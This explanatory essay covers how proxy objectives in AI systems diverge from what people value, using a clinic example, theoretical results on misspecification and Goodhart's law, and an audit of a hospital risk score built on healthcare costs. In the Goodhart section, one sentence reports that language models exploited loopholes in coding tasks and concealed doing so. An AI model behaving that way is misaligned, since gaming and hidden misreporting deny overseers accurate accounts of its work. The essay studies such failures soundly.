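# Asking Stakeholders What They Value in Order to Correct AI Objectives Built on Proxies

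## What AI systems optimise, what people want from them, and how the two come apart

An AI system's objective is the quantity its designers train or program it to maximise or minimise. For a program that plans delivery routes, the objective might be total driving time. For a recommender system, the software that picks what a video site or social network shows next, it is often some count of what users do. The people affected by these systems usually care about something close to the objective but not quite the same. They want parcels to arrive unbroken as well as quickly, and they want to watch videos they won't later regret watching. One remedy is to ask people what they value and change the objective to fit their answers. Researchers and companies have tried this in organ allocation, medicine, social media feeds and chatbot training. Whether it can work depends a good deal on what was wrong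 with the original objective.

### Objectives, labels and proxies

Building an objective means expressing a goal mathematically, and parts of the goal are lost in the process. Shen, Tao and colleagues (2023), in *Towards Regulatable AI Systems*, give the example of a self-driving car. If an engineer writes the goal of driving safely as "always give way", the car may never turn at a busy junction, because the rule doesn't reward progress towards its destination.

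Many systems learn from records instead of following a rule. A bank, for example, can train a model on its past loans to predict which applicants will repay. Each loan has a label, the recorded value the model learns to predict, which here is "repaid" or "defaulted". Training adjusts the model to match these labels as closely as possible. Matching the labels is therefore the model's objective, and whoever chooses the label in effect chooses what the model is for.

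The label is very often a proxy, a measurable quantity that designers use in place of something important but hard to measure. *Ground(less) Truth* (Guerdan, Wu and colleagues, 2023) lists several from systems that support human decisions: re-arrest in place of reoffending, loan default for creditworthiness, a supervisor's review for job performance, and the cost of care for medical need. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) describes this with terms from measurement theory, in which a student's mathematical ability is a construct and an exam is one procedure for measuring it.

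Designers have decent reasons for using proxies. Proxy data is plentiful, cheap to collect and usually already recorded for another purpose. A hospital, for example, is likely to have a bill for every patient but a careful assessment of need for only a few. *The Effects of Reward Misspecification* (Pan, Bhatia and Steinhardt, 2022) adds that some proxies are easier to optimise. It describes engineers who want a recommender system to improve users' sense of well-being but use click-through rates or watch-time because well-being is hard to measure. However, *Patterns, predictions, and actions* warns that "a poor target variable cannot be ironed out with additional data". More arrest records would teach a model more about arrests, but not about how arrests differ from crime.

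### A clinic that counts patients

Suppose a clinic with a long waiting list installs a scheduling system and rewards it for the number of patients seen, a figure the booking software already records. Patients want appointments soon, but they also want time to have things explained, such as what the diagnosis means, why the doctor has changed their tablets, and which symptoms should bring them back. The system fills the day with the shortest appointments the clinic allows, so it scores well on its objective while patients go home with unanswered questions.

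Three different faults could lie behind those patients' complaints, and a repair for one will not fix another. It helps to write the objective as a sum, as Shi and Knox (2026), in *A Framework for Designing Reward Functions*, do:

R = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₙxₙ

R is the score that the system tries to raise. Each x is a measurable goal, such as the number of patients seen, and each w is a weight that sets how much that goal counts relative to the others. Only the proportions between the weights matter, so doubling every weight would not change the system's choices.

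The clinic may have left out a goal, since its sum has only one term and does not include explanation. Guerdan and colleagues use an existing name, omitted payoffs, for things that people care about and that the available labels do not fully reflect. Fixing the omission means adding a term to the sum. A missing goal is mathematically the same as a goal with a weight of zero, but the clinic cannot simply raise that weight, because it has never recorded an x for the goal.

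The clinic's objective may also include the right goals but weight them wrongly. Suppose it adds a term for explanation, but with a weight so small that seeing one more patient always beats a longer talk. The clinic already has the data it needs and only has to change the weight. Too large a weight would make appointments longer than necessary and the waiting list would grow. Some wrong weights do little damage. In traffic simulations, Pan and colleagues set one penalty at a time too low. Results on the measure they cared about got worse when the penalty for lane changes was too low, but not when the penalty for acceleration was.

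Finally, the objective may include the right goal at a sensible weight but measure it poorly. The clinic might use booked minutes to measure explanation, though a doctor can spend most of a long appointment typing. The count of patients seen has a similar weakness, since someone who leaves confused and comes back a week later is counted twice. *Risk Scores, Label Bias, and Everything but the Kitchen Sink* (2023) distinguishes random from systematic error in a proxy. If the error is only random noise, statisticians can often still get unbiased estimates. If it is systematic, as research suggests it is when arrests stand in for offences, a model can predict re-arrest well and still be wrong about who reoffends. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) credits Jacobs and Wallach with the argument that many failures of fairness start when a proxy does not match the concept it is meant to measure,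 such as "risk" or "merit".

Confusing the faults can make matters worse. If the clinic decides that explanation has too little weight and responds by raising the weight on booked minutes, appointments will get longer and include more typing.

The boundaries between these categories are not always clear. Pan and colleagues sort faulty objectives into those with wrong weights, those that use a different measure of the same concept, and those that measure too narrow an area, as when a city monitors congestion only on its highways and so pushes traffic onto local streets. They put a simulated epidemic policy in the second category, although its objective left out one goal, political cost, altogether.

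### What people can tell designers

A stakeholder is anyone who uses a system, runs it or is affected by its decisions. At the clinic, the stakeholders are patients, people still on the waiting list, doctors, receptionists, and the manager responsible for the budget. In *Making AI Evaluation Deployment-Relevant Through Context Specification*, Holmes, Lacerda and Schwartz (2026) would also consult anyone who stands to gain or lose influence from the choice of what to measure.

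A stated preference is what people say they want when asked, and a revealed preference is what their behaviour suggests they want. *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences* (2022) takes the idea of revealed preference from the economist Paul Samuelson's 1938 work and that of stated preference from a 1988 paper by Kroes and Sheldon. The two can conflict. For example, a patient may tell a survey that she wants a long appointment, then click on the earliest slot, which happens to be short. Behaviour on a platform is harder to interpret because the platform helps to shape it, and its designers may be unable to tell whether their system has learned its users' preferences or changed them.

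Preferences concern what somebody wants, while reported outcomes concern how things went. The FDA, the American drug regulator, defines a patient-reported outcome measure as a report on the patient's health that comes directly from the patient, "without amendment or interpretation" by a clinician or anyone else. These reports usually cover symptoms, everyday function and quality of life. The essay *Patient- and person-reports on healthcare* criticises how much definitions differ in practice. Some include how patients manage a condition as well as the condition itself.

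The equivalent for products is the user-reported outcome, a user's own account of how good or useful an experience was, such as a rating after a film. According to *Recognising the importance of preference change* (2022), industry has widely dropped recommender systems that draw on such ratings because they were less effective at predicting what users would do. That is a weak reason if the aim was to find out what people thought of the film, since a rating may fail to predict the next click because it captures something that clicks miss. The reflections of young American social media users in *Understanding the Gap Between Stated and Revealed Preferences in News Curation* (2026) suggest a simpler explanation, that platforms keep using engagement metrics (records of behaviour such as clicks, shares and time spent) because they suit their business.

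### Which faults asking can reveal

Asking people what they value is most useful when designers have left out a goal. A patient asked "what matters to you about your appointment?" is likely to mention explanation within a minute or two. Shi and Knox suggest listing everything people want from a task, asking why each item matters, and repeating the question until it reveals no deeper reasons. For example, people may want to "avoid tolls" to reduce cost and "drive smoothly" for the passenger's comfort. Holmes and colleagues do something similar with an imagined rail company that wants AI software to help screen job applicants. They link a worry, such as whether the tool is creating rework for staff, to a named, measurable property, in this case productivity.

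The question has to be open, however, because a fixed questionnaire can capture only the goals its designers had already thought of. In *Abstract Priorities, Concrete Rewards*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu (2026) analysed data from 1,396 people who had rated how important attributes such as factual accuracy and safety were to them in chatbot answers, and had then scored real answers. Features not covered by the survey, including an answer's length, its formatting and whether it contained refusal language, were at least as strongly associated with the scores as the researchers' text-based measures of the surveyed attributes.

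Asking can also reveal a wrong weight, but only if the question forces a choice. Plain ratings of importance are not much use, because people rate nearly everything as important. On a scale from 0 to 100, the participants in Chen and colleagues' data gave helpfulness an average of 89.6, factuality 88.7 and fluency 86.8, and a designer could not set three weights from those averages. "Would you wait another week for a longer appointment?" is a much better question, because the answer gives some indication of how much waiting a person would accept for more explanation. Such questions are the core of preference elicitation, the practice of asking people structured questions to infer what they value and how they trade one thing against another.

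Asking people what they value does almost nothing to help when designers have measured a goal badly. A patient who says that explanation matters has not told the clinic whether booked minutes are a good measure of it. The clinic must compare booked minutes with some other measure of explanation. Patients can supply one if the clinic asks them on the way out whether they understood what the doctor told them. Their answers would be reports of an outcome, not preferences. Shi and Knox likewise choose the passenger's own satisfaction score as the measure of passenger discomfort. They also have other remedies for weak proxies, such as using several at once, chosen so that a system could game all of them together only by doing something close to what the designers wanted.

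Reported outcomes are also incomplete because, as Guerdan and colleagues point out, data include the outcome only of the action that somebody took. A patient who had a ten-minute appointment can report how it went, but not how a twenty-minute one would have gone. People who gave up on the waiting list don't report outcomes at all.

### Whose answers count

Suppose the clinic has done all of this well and finds that the patients in the consulting room want longer appointments, the people on the waiting list want any appointment at all, and the doctors want to finish on time. No further survey will settle how to weigh these answers against one another. What people value is an empirical question that researchers can get right or wrong, but somebody has to decide, and defend, whose answers count and for how much. Aggregation, which means combining several people's preferences into one objective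 or decision, always involves that choice, even when it is a simple average.

*Beyond Preference-based Value-alignment* (Li, 2026) gives an example of how pooling people's answers can hide differences between groups. Nurses' training may emphasise holistic care and speaking up for the patient, while physicians' training may put more emphasis on accurate diagnosis and treatment. If developers merge the two groups' answers, they lose this difference and can't design for it. Li also cites work by Bergman and colleagues in which discussions with historically disadvantaged groups in the United States produced rules for AI that differed from the developers' own, a difference that a developer consulting only people like its own staff would have missed.

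### Behaviour, considered answers, or agreed standards

Researchers disagree about which evidence designers should trust. Some favour behaviour. Ellis and Huang (2026), in *Should I State or Should I Show?*, had 267 people choose between lotteries and then write instructions for an AI agent that would choose for them. An agent that saw only a person's past choices predicted 74% of that person's later choices, against 71% for an agent with the written instructions, although about a quarter of the participants did better with instructions. Others put more trust in what people want on reflection. Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2022), in *The Challenge of Understanding What Users Want*, picture a party guest who absent-mindedly empties a bowl of potato chips. A host who concludes that the guest would like a refill may be making things worse, and a platform that sincerely wants happy users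 can make the same mistake with long sessions. Ellis and Huang scored both agents against further choices, which is reasonable for lotteries but not for the chips, where the dispute is whether choices show what the person wants. A third group thinks neither kind of evidence is enough. Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, argue that preferences shift with context and do not capture people's values in full, so AI systems should follow standards that fit their social role, as a good assistant would, and all relevant stakeholders should negotiate and agree on those standards. That takes more work than a survey, and Li worries that the work of producing and explaining values falls on the communities affected, and that those with the fewest means to organise may end up with the worst-fitting systems.

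## Theory: when optimising a proxy makes people worse off

Whether consulting stakeholders is worth the time depends partly on whether an objective that covers, say, two of the four things people care about still leaves them better off than before. Several mathematical models examine this question. In most of them, people are better off at first but eventually lose that gain, and when this happens depends on details that a designer can sometimes check.

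### A clinic with one goal missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes a designer who cares about several attributes of the world. The designer's utility, a number for how good things are overall, rises whenever one attribute rises and the others stay the same. Resources are limited, so beyond some point raising one attribute means lowering another. The designer gives an AI system an objective that covers only some of the attributes, and the system increases the value of that objective step by step for as long as it can.

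Their example is a recommender system whose designer values ad revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Ad revenue is easy to measure and well-being is extremely hard to measure, so the objective covers only revenue and engagement quality. The designer's utility rises at first, levels off and then drops quickly. The same thing happens whichever two of the four attributes the designer picks.

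Suppose the clinic has 100 minutes of a doctor's time, of which t go to seeing more patients and c to explaining things to them. Let the true value of a split be ln t + ln c, where ln is the natural logarithm. The logarithms give each use of time diminishing returns, so going from 10 minutes of explanation to 20 is worth as much as going from 40 to 80. The scheduling system optimises the proxy ln t, which leaves out explanation.

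| Minutes seeing patients (t) | Minutes explaining (c) | Proxy (ln t) | True value (ln t + ln c) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 90 | 2.30 | 6.80 |
| 50 | 50 | 3.91 | 7.82 |
| 90 | 10 | 4.50 | 6.80 |
| 99 | 1 | 4.60 | 4.60 |
| 99.9 | 0.1 | 4.60 | 2.30 |

At t = 10 the clinic is seeing too few patients, so the system helps at first, and a manager who checked after a month might be pleased. Past t = 50 the same rule does harm, and by t = 90 true value is back to its starting level. Raising t from 99 to 99.9 increases the proxy by less than 0.01 but lowers true value for patients by 2.3. True value has no lower bound, because ln c falls without limit as c approaches zero.

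If the system is given the missing goal at half its true weight, it maximises ln t + ½ ln c and settles at t = 66.7, where the true value is 7.71, only 0.12 below the best possible. The weight would have to shrink to a ninth of its true size before the clinic was no better off than at the start. In this model a missing goal does far more harm than a wrong weight, which is a reason to ask people open questions about what matters before using more laborious methods to estimate exact weights.

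### When the loss has no limit

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell prove that the pattern is general under certain conditions. They first show that if the optimisation settles, every attribute missing from the objective ends at its lowest possible level. Otherwise, the system could lower a missing attribute further, use the freed resources to raise one in the objective, and score higher, so it would not have settled yet. This does not prove harm, since the lowest possible level might be tolerable.

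The loss becomes unlimited under two further conditions. The first is compactness, which means that for any level of utility, the set of feasible states that reach at least that level is closed and bounded. Loosely, pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or bad. The clinic meets this condition, since splits with a utility of at least 6, for example, all keep t between about 4 and 96 minutes, and similar limits exist for any other level. The second condition is that at least one missing attribute can fall far enough. If both hold, continued optimisation eventually pushes the designer's utility below any given level, whichever optimisation algorithm is used. Without compactness this is not guaranteed, because for some incomplete objective a system can keep raising its score for ever while utility keeps returning to a decent level.

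Diminishing returns are the usual cause. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell define the sensitivity of an attribute as, roughly, the extra utility from spending one more unit of resources on it. At the clinic the sensitivities are 1/t and 1/c. At the start, moving a minute from explaining to seeing patients gains about 1/10 and loses about 1/90. The sensitivities are equal at t = 50, and every minute moved after that loses more utility than it gains.

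Neth argues in *Against Proxy Optimization* that compactness is the wrong condition. First, it doesn't guarantee that anyone ends up worse off, because a lower limit on the missing attribute may stop the optimisation early. If the clinic's contract guarantees 20 minutes of explanation, the system stops at t = 80, where the value is 7.38, and patients are better off than at the start. Second, compactness rules out any utility function with a minimum, although a bad proxy can surely make people worse off even if there is a limit to how bad things can get. If we score each of the clinic's splits by t × c instead of by logarithms, the splits stay in the same order but no score can fall below zero. The score still rises from 900 at the start to 2,500 at the midpoint, then falls to 99 at t = 99.

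Neth proposes two conditions to replace it. Minimal Balance holds if at least one attribute missing from the proxy is above its floor in the best feasible state. Optimising the proxy then cannot lead to the best state. Actual Balance is stricter and holds if some missing attribute is above its floor now and every feasible state with that attribute at its floor is worse than the present one. Optimising the proxy then eventually leaves people worse off than doing nothing.

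The best split at the clinic has 50 minutes of explanation, so Minimal Balance holds for any floor under 50 minutes. The clinic starts at 90 minutes of explanation, so Actual Balance holds only if the floor is under 10. With a floor of 5 minutes, the system ends at t = 95 and a value of 6.16, below the original 6.80. A clinic that already ran well would have more to lose. If it started at the even split, any floor under 50 would satisfy Actual Balance. A designer could check this condition by asking patients whether they would prefer the clinic as it is or one with plenty of appointments and hardly any explanation.

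These results describe where optimisation ends up, not how long it takes to get there. A clinic might optimise a bad objective for years before the harm outweighed the good.

### Wrong weights are not always cheap

The theorems cover objectives that leave attributes out, and Neth notes that objectives with the wrong weights are a different case. In the clinic example, a wrong weight causes only a small loss because of the logarithms. Suppose instead that the value of each activity were proportional to the time spent on it, with a true total value of t + 1.5c. The best plan would spend all 100 minutes on explanation, for a value of 150. If the weight on c were halved, the system would spend all 100 minutes on seeing patients, for a value of 100, just as it would if the objective left out explanation. In real clinics, the first minute of explanation is presumably worth more than the fortieth,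 but not every goal has diminishing returns.

Results from simulations are also mixed. Pan and colleagues tried nine faulty objectives, some with wrong weights and some with other faults. Five lowered the true reward. In four, behaviour changed abruptly as the researchers made the model more capable, so a test on a weaker model would have given little warning.

*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes a worse case, in which an objective gives a little credit to something people value only as a means. In its simplest illustration, Alice picks vegetables over ice cream, and she would do so whether she likes vegetables or dislikes them but wants to be healthy. An AI assistant should cook more vegetables in the first case and look for healthier ice cream in the second.

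Marklund and colleagues use a toy world to show how badly an objective can fail when it confuses means with ends. The world has three states: a waiting state worth 0, an intermediate step worth −1, and a goal worth a large amount M. After each visit to the goal, the system spends a long time back in the waiting state. If the objective credits the intermediate step with even M/20, the highest-scoring behaviour is to stay on that step forever, which actually loses 1 per turn, the worst possible outcome in that world. They prove that any fixed degree of confusion between means and ends, however slight, has this effect once the goal is valuable enough and the wait long enough. The theorem covers only this toy world, but they expect the same problem wherever people highly value something that a system can reach only rarely, and a step towards it is easy to repeat.

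This matters when building an objective from people's choices, because people choose with the future in mind. Van Roy (2025) gives an example in the lecture notes *Reward Learning* from the video game Montezuma's Revenge, where the player has to climb a ladder on the way to a key. Researchers asked people to choose between short clips of play, fitted an objective to their choices and trained a system on it. The system climbed to the top of the ladder and stayed there. Asking people why they chose as they did, and repeating the question as Shi and Knox suggest, is one way to distinguish the key, which they value, from the ladder, which only helps the player reach it.

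### Goodhart's law and the employee with two tasks

The general observation is much older than these models. In 1975 the economist Charles Goodhart wrote, about monetary policy, that statistical patterns tend to break down once people try to use them for control. According to *The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (2025), Keith Hoskin later reworded the remark and Marilyn Strathern popularised it. The familiar version is that when a measure becomes a target, it ceases to be a good measure.

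Manheim and Garrabrant (2018), in *Categorizing Variants of Goodhart's Law*, distinguish four ways this can happen. In the regressional variant, the proxy tracks the goal imperfectly, so top scores are partly due to favourable errors. *Embedded Agency* (2019) gives the example of drafting basketball players on height alone, and calls the regressional variant the easiest to counter, since a statistician who knows how noisy the proxy is can discount high scores. In the extremal variant, the proxy tracks the goal over the usual range but diverges from it outside that range, as it does at the clinic once t passes 50.

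In the causal variant, the proxy and the goal are correlated, but raising the proxy does nothing for the goal. *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022) gives the example of chatbot answers. Long answers may tend to be better because informative answers tend to be long, but a system that learns to favour length will produce longer answers that are no better. In the adversarial variant, somebody games the measure, as when a doctor splits one appointment into two to raise the patient count. AI systems can also game measures. The models in the 2022 experiments were too weak to do this, but the paper warned that later ones might. Neth cites more recent work in which language models exploited loopholes in coding tasks and hid that they had done so.

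Optimising a proxy too hard can be useless or harmful. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, call these the weak and strong forms of Goodhart's law, and prove that the outcome depends on how often the proxy and the goal differ by a very large amount. If such gaps are not especially rare, optimising the proxy hard can do harm.

A version of the clinic's problem arises in ordinary employment. In *Multitask Principal–Agent Analyses* (1991), Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom considered an employee who divides effort among several tasks, only some of which the employer can measure. If time spent on one task leaves less for another, a bonus for the measured work leads the employee to neglect the rest, and the employer can end up worse off even if the measurement is perfectly accurate. The standard example is a teacher whose pay depends on test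 scores and who spends less time on whatever the tests don't cover. When the unmeasured task matters enough, the best contract may be a flat wage, provided the employee will do a reasonable amount of everything without a bonus.

That remedy relies on the employee's willingness to do the job properly. The AI system in Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's model is connected to the designer's values only through its objective, so it has no such willingness. The nearest equivalent to a flat wage is to optimise the proxy less.

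### Limiting the damage

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell analyse remedies that leave the objective incomplete. The simplest is to forbid the system to change anything the objective omits. If the missing attributes don't change, every gain in the proxy is a gain in true utility. At the clinic this means fixing explanation at 90 minutes, and since the other 10 are already in use, the system can't improve anything. The rule helps only when some time is unused. A clinic that spent 10 minutes seeing patients and 40 explaining, and left the other 50 unused, could raise t to 60 and the true value from 5.99 to 7.78. The larger difficulty is that a designer who left attributes out because they were unknown or hard to measure can't easily hold them fixed.

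Alternatively, the designer can check on the system at regular intervals and change the objective or switch the system off. Checking alone guarantees nothing, because the system might wreck a missing attribute for a tiny gain in the proxy before the first check. A designer who plans for the worst case should therefore switch it off at once. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell restore a guarantee by adding two assumptions. The system must be efficient, which means it takes from the missing attributes only what it can turn into gains elsewhere, and it must change the world slowly enough for the designer to react. The designer then puts the attributes with the highest sensitivity into the objective and revises the choice as things change. At the clinic, the designer would run the system on ln t from t = 10 and stop it at t = 50.

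Combining the two remedies works even better in theory. If the objective always covers the most and the least sensitive attributes, and the system leaves everything else alone, the process converges on the best feasible state. Neth objects that the designer would need to be able to measure every attribute and know how much each one matters at every point, and would then hardly need a proxy.

Neth's own, more modest suggestion is to build the best proxy available, optimise it until things start getting worse, then stop and try to build a better one. This requires only knowing whether things are getting better or worse, which patients leaving the clinic could report. It won't necessarily find the best split, and even the direction of change can be hard to judge, because the effects may take months to appear or something unrelated, such as a bad flu season, may be making everybody's appointments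 worse. Van Roy would have the system ask before it does anything drastic. In his retelling of the Midas story, the genie could have checked whether the king meant his food to turn to gold too.

### Why watching users is not enough

Watching what people do is the easiest way to tell whether things are getting worse, but it can fail even when a platform's only goal is to make users happy. Kleinberg and colleagues show this in a model based on their comparison of platforms to the host with the potato chips.

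In the model each user has two selves. The impulsive self moves on to the next item whenever the current one appeals to it, which happens with probability p, the "moreishness" of the content. The reflective self looks ahead. It gets a value of v from an average item, and after each item it still wants more with probability q. Every item also costs W, the value of whatever else the user could be doing. A visit therefore has two stages: a stretch that the reflective self is glad of, and a stretch in which the user stays only because the impulsive self keeps reaching for one more. Adding up the two stages gives:

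expected utility = (v − W)/(1 − q) − pW/(1 − p)

expected session length = 1/(1 − q) + p/(1 − p)

If the expected utility is negative, the reflective self keeps the user away altogether.

For example, two feeds might both have v = 6 and W = 1, with q = 0.9 and p = 0.5 on feed A and q = 0.5 and p = 0.9 on feed B. Users look at an average of 11 items per visit on both feeds, but their expected utility is 49 on feed A and 1 on feed B. Swapping p and q leaves the entire distribution of session lengths unchanged, so a platform could not tell from session lengths alone which feed was better for its users, however many visits it recorded.

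Experiments on the platform can mislead in the same way. If designers make feed B slightly more moreish, visits get longer and the change looks like a success. But somewhere between p = 0.90 and p = 0.92, the expected utility drops below zero and the user quits. Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when only moreishness varies, the setting with the longest visits leaves users with a utility of exactly zero. Long visits can also mislead when impulse plays no part, as when someone has to sit through a long series of instructional videos because nobody made a short one. Engagement works well as an objective if no content is very moreish and all of it has roughly equal value. Designers can't tell from session lengths whether their platform meets these conditions.

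Users who have long visits but come back less often are a warning sign, and so are users who leave as soon as the platform suggests a break. Kleinberg and colleagues also recommend surveys asking people how much time they had wanted to spend. In the model, the gap between that and the time they did spend directly measures moreishness. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so the researchers suggest using them mainly to find where longer visits go with happier users, and relying on engagement only there. The model contains no data, so field experiments are needed to show how real feeds compare with it.

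### What the models take for granted

Nearly all of these arguments assume that people have a true utility that exists before anyone asks about it and stays the same while the system runs, but some require more of that utility than others. Compactness requires a numerical scale, Actual Balance requires only a ranking of outcomes, which can be incomplete, and Minimal Balance requires only a best outcome. A patient who can't say how many minutes of waiting a minute of explanation is worth may still be sure that today's clinic is better than one with no explanation. That is enough to steer a designer away from a proxy, but not enough to set a weight. If people's answers change with the wording of the question, as some researchers suspect, even the ranking becomes doubtful, and a designer who updates the objective after every survey may be responding to noise.

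Using a single utility function also requires somebody to have already decided how to weigh one person against another. For a person on the clinic's waiting list who cares twice as much about being seen as about explanation, the best split is t = 66.7, which earlier looked like the product of a wrong weight. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell leave combining several people's preferences to future work. Kleinberg and colleagues resolve a similar conflict within one person by assuming that the reflective self's wishes are the user's real preferences.

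Finally, the remedies assume that the designer knows which attributes exist, even if the objective can't include them all. The system can still reduce an attribute that nobody has thought of, but the designer can't hold it fixed or add it to the objective. At the clinic, this might be the chance to see the same doctor each time, which patients may not think to mention while they have it. That is a good reason to ask them open questions before the system starts and again a few months later.

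## Audits of deployed systems: health costs as a stand-in for medical need

Theory can show how a proxy might harm people, but finding out whether it does requires an audit, which compares what a system in use produces with its intended purpose. Outsiders can rarely do this well because companies keep their algorithms and training data private. For *Dissecting racial bias in an algorithm* (2019), Obermeyer, Powers and colleagues had unusually good access to software that American hospitals use to choose patients for extra care. They had its inputs, objective and scores, as well as records of what happened to the patients afterwards.

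### How the software chose patients

Many American health systems run care-management programmes that give people with complicated illnesses dedicated nurses and extra appointments with their primary care doctor. Places are expensive, so the health systems want to give them to the patients who would benefit most. Benefit is very hard to predict, so they assume that the patients with the greatest medical need benefit most and try to predict which patients those will be. The developers of the prediction software used a patient's total medical costs over the following year as the label for need. Cost was therefore a proxy for need, which was a proxy for benefit. The audit tested whether cost was a good proxy for need.

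By industry estimates, such tools score about 200 million people a year in the United States. This one used data from the previous year's insurance claims, including age, sex, diagnoses, procedures, medicines and costs, but not race. The hospital automatically referred anyone who scored above the 97th percentile to the programme. It sent background information to the doctors of patients above the 55th percentile and asked them to consider enrolling those patients.

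Obermeyer and colleagues studied 6,079 Black and 43,539 White patients, all insured, at a large academic hospital between 2013 and 2015. They compared how sick patients with the same score turned out to be, mainly by counting active chronic conditions. At the 97th percentile of scores, Black patients had 4.8 conditions on average and White patients had 3.8. At equal scores, Black patients also had higher blood pressure, higher blood sugar, more severe kidney failure and worse anaemia. Using earlier long-term studies, the researchers calculated that the difference in blood sugar alone implied a 30% difference in death rates.

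They then used a simulation to estimate how many places this affected. They replaced healthier White patients above the 97th percentile with sicker Black patients from below it, until the next swap would have exchanged two equally sick people. The Black share of the group above the cutoff rose from 17.7% to 46.5%. The 46.5% figure shows how large the disparity was, but better software would probably not achieve it, because the swaps used the conditions that patients turned out to have, which nobody knows in advance.

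### Accurate about costs, wrong about illness

The software was good at the task its developers had set. At the median score, Black patients went on to cost $5,147 in the following year and White patients $4,995. In the top 5% of scores the figures were $35,541 and $34,059. Statisticians call a score calibrated across groups if it means the same thing for each of them:

E[Y | R, Black] = E[Y | R, White]

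Here R is the score, Y is the outcome, and E[Y | R, Black] is the average outcome among Black patients with that score. The equation roughly holds if Y is cost but fails if Y is the number of chronic conditions.

Both can be true because illness produces costs only when somebody treats it. Among patients with the same number of chronic conditions, Black patients cost $1,801 less a year than White patients. If, hypothetically, each condition led to $2,000 of care for a White patient and $1,600 for a Black patient, a predicted cost of $8,000 would mean four conditions in the White patient and five in the Black patient, and the software would give them the same score.

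Obermeyer and colleagues list several possible reasons for the lower spending on Black patients. Poorer patients may struggle with transport, childcare or time off work, even when they have insurance. Doctors may treat Black patients differently, and Black patients may have less trust in doctors. The researchers cite a trial that randomly assigned Black patients to Black or White doctors and found that those with a Black doctor took up more of the recommended preventive care. Black patients also had less spending on specialists and surgery, and more on emergency visits and dialysis.

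A systematic error of this kind is usually called label bias. In the clinic example, the hospital had the right goal but measured it badly. *Racial Bias in Clinical and Population Health Algorithms* (Coots, Linn and colleagues, 2024) describes a similar concern about the Framingham score, a heart-risk calculator that predicted coronary heart disease but not heart failure. Because Black Americans have higher rates of heart failure, the score could understate their overall risk.

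### What a different label changed

Obermeyer and colleagues trained three new models on the hospital's data, changing only the label. One predicted total costs, another the avoidable costs of emergency visits and hospital stays, and the third the number of active chronic conditions. The table describes the patients whom each model placed in its top 3%.

| Label | Share of all costs | Share of avoidable costs | Share of active chronic conditions | Black patients in the group |
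|---|---|---|---|---|
| Total costs | 16.5% | 18.7% | 10.5% | 14.1% |
| Avoidable costs | 14.2% | 21.5% | 13.0% | 21.0% |
| Active chronic conditions | 12.1% | 18.2% | 14.8% | 26.7% |

The model trained on chronic conditions selected almost twice as many Black patients as the one trained on total costs. It was worse at finding expensive patients, but about as good at finding those with avoidable costs. A hospital that hoped to save money by preventing emergencies would have lost very little by switching, though if it cared only about avoidable costs, it would have done better to predict those directly.

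The software's manufacturer repeated the analysis on 3.7 million insured patients nationwide. By its measure, Black patients had 48,772 more active chronic conditions than White patients with the same scores. A label the researchers suggested, which combined health with cost, cut the excess by 84%, to 7,758. The researchers and the company then planned to develop the idea further for a later version of the software.

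Press reports identified the product as Impact Pro, sold by Optum, a subsidiary of UnitedHealth Group. According to Fierce Healthcare's *New York insurance regulator to probe Optum algorithm for racial bias*, UnitedHealth welcomed the researchers' "validation that the cost model was highly predictive of cost". The model did predict cost well, but the problem was that cost was being used as a stand-in for medical need. The company added that the score was only one of the factors meant to guide enrolment, and that the most important was a doctor's knowledge of the patient.

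Doctors at the audited hospital did not correct much of the software's error when they enrolled patients. Of the patients enrolled, 19.2% were Black. Choosing at random among patients with similar scores would have given 18.3%, a difference small enough to be chance. Choosing the patients with the worst predicted health at each score level would have given 26.9%. Some of the gap between 19.2% and 26.9% may be due to eligibility rules and other things that the simulation left out.

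### The patients' part in the repair

The researchers chose all the replacement labels from data the hospital had already recorded. They did not ask any patient what the programme ought to achieve. Their repair was a better proxy for a goal the health system had already set.

Changing the label was enough to do a lot of good here, and nobody needed a survey to establish that the care programme should go to sick people. But the new labels also involve value judgements. Counting chronic conditions gives each the same weight, although a patient might find one far harder to live with than another. A label that combines health and cost needs a weight for each, and preference elicitation is one way to set those weights. Other researchers have trained models on patients' own reports of their symptoms, which comes closer to asking patients what they value.

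The audit team went on to advise other organisations. *Algorithmic Bias Playbook* (Obermeyer, Nissan and colleagues, 2021) describes one, a health plan, that did involve patients. The plan set up a committee of doctors, employers, policymakers and patients, which wrote a framework for using and buying algorithms. This gave patients some influence over how the plan judged its software, but not a direct choice of label.

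### Models that learn what doctors do

The health system's behaviour can also get into a model through its inputs. Medical records show both the state of a patient's body, such as a blood test result, and what clinicians decided, such as ordering that test in the middle of the night. *Machine learning for patient risk stratification* (Beaulieu-Jones, Yuan and colleagues, 2021) tested how well a model could predict from the decisions alone, using billing data from 42.9 million admissions to 973 American hospitals. The fullest models had basic details about each patient and hospital, plus a list of what clinicians had ordered or used on the first day, but no test results.

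The researchers scored the models by AUC. For hospital deaths, this is the chance that a model gives a randomly chosen patient who died a higher risk score than a randomly chosen patient who survived. A score of 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect. The billing models scored 0.89 for deaths, 0.71 for readmission within 30 days and 0.82 for long stays. Published models that used full medical records, including test results and doctors' notes, had scored 0.95, 0.77 and 0.86. The comparison is rough because the published models came from only two hospitals, but much of what an elaborate model predicts about a patient may reflect what the doctor already suspects.

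Suppose a doctor orders a troponin test, which detects damage to the heart. The model may learn that patients who have this test are at risk of a heart attack. If the result is normal, the doctor may rule out a heart attack, while the model still rates the patient as high risk because the doctor ordered the test. Beaulieu-Jones and colleagues accept that such predictions have some value, but the predictions are much less useful for advising the doctor whose decisions they repeat.

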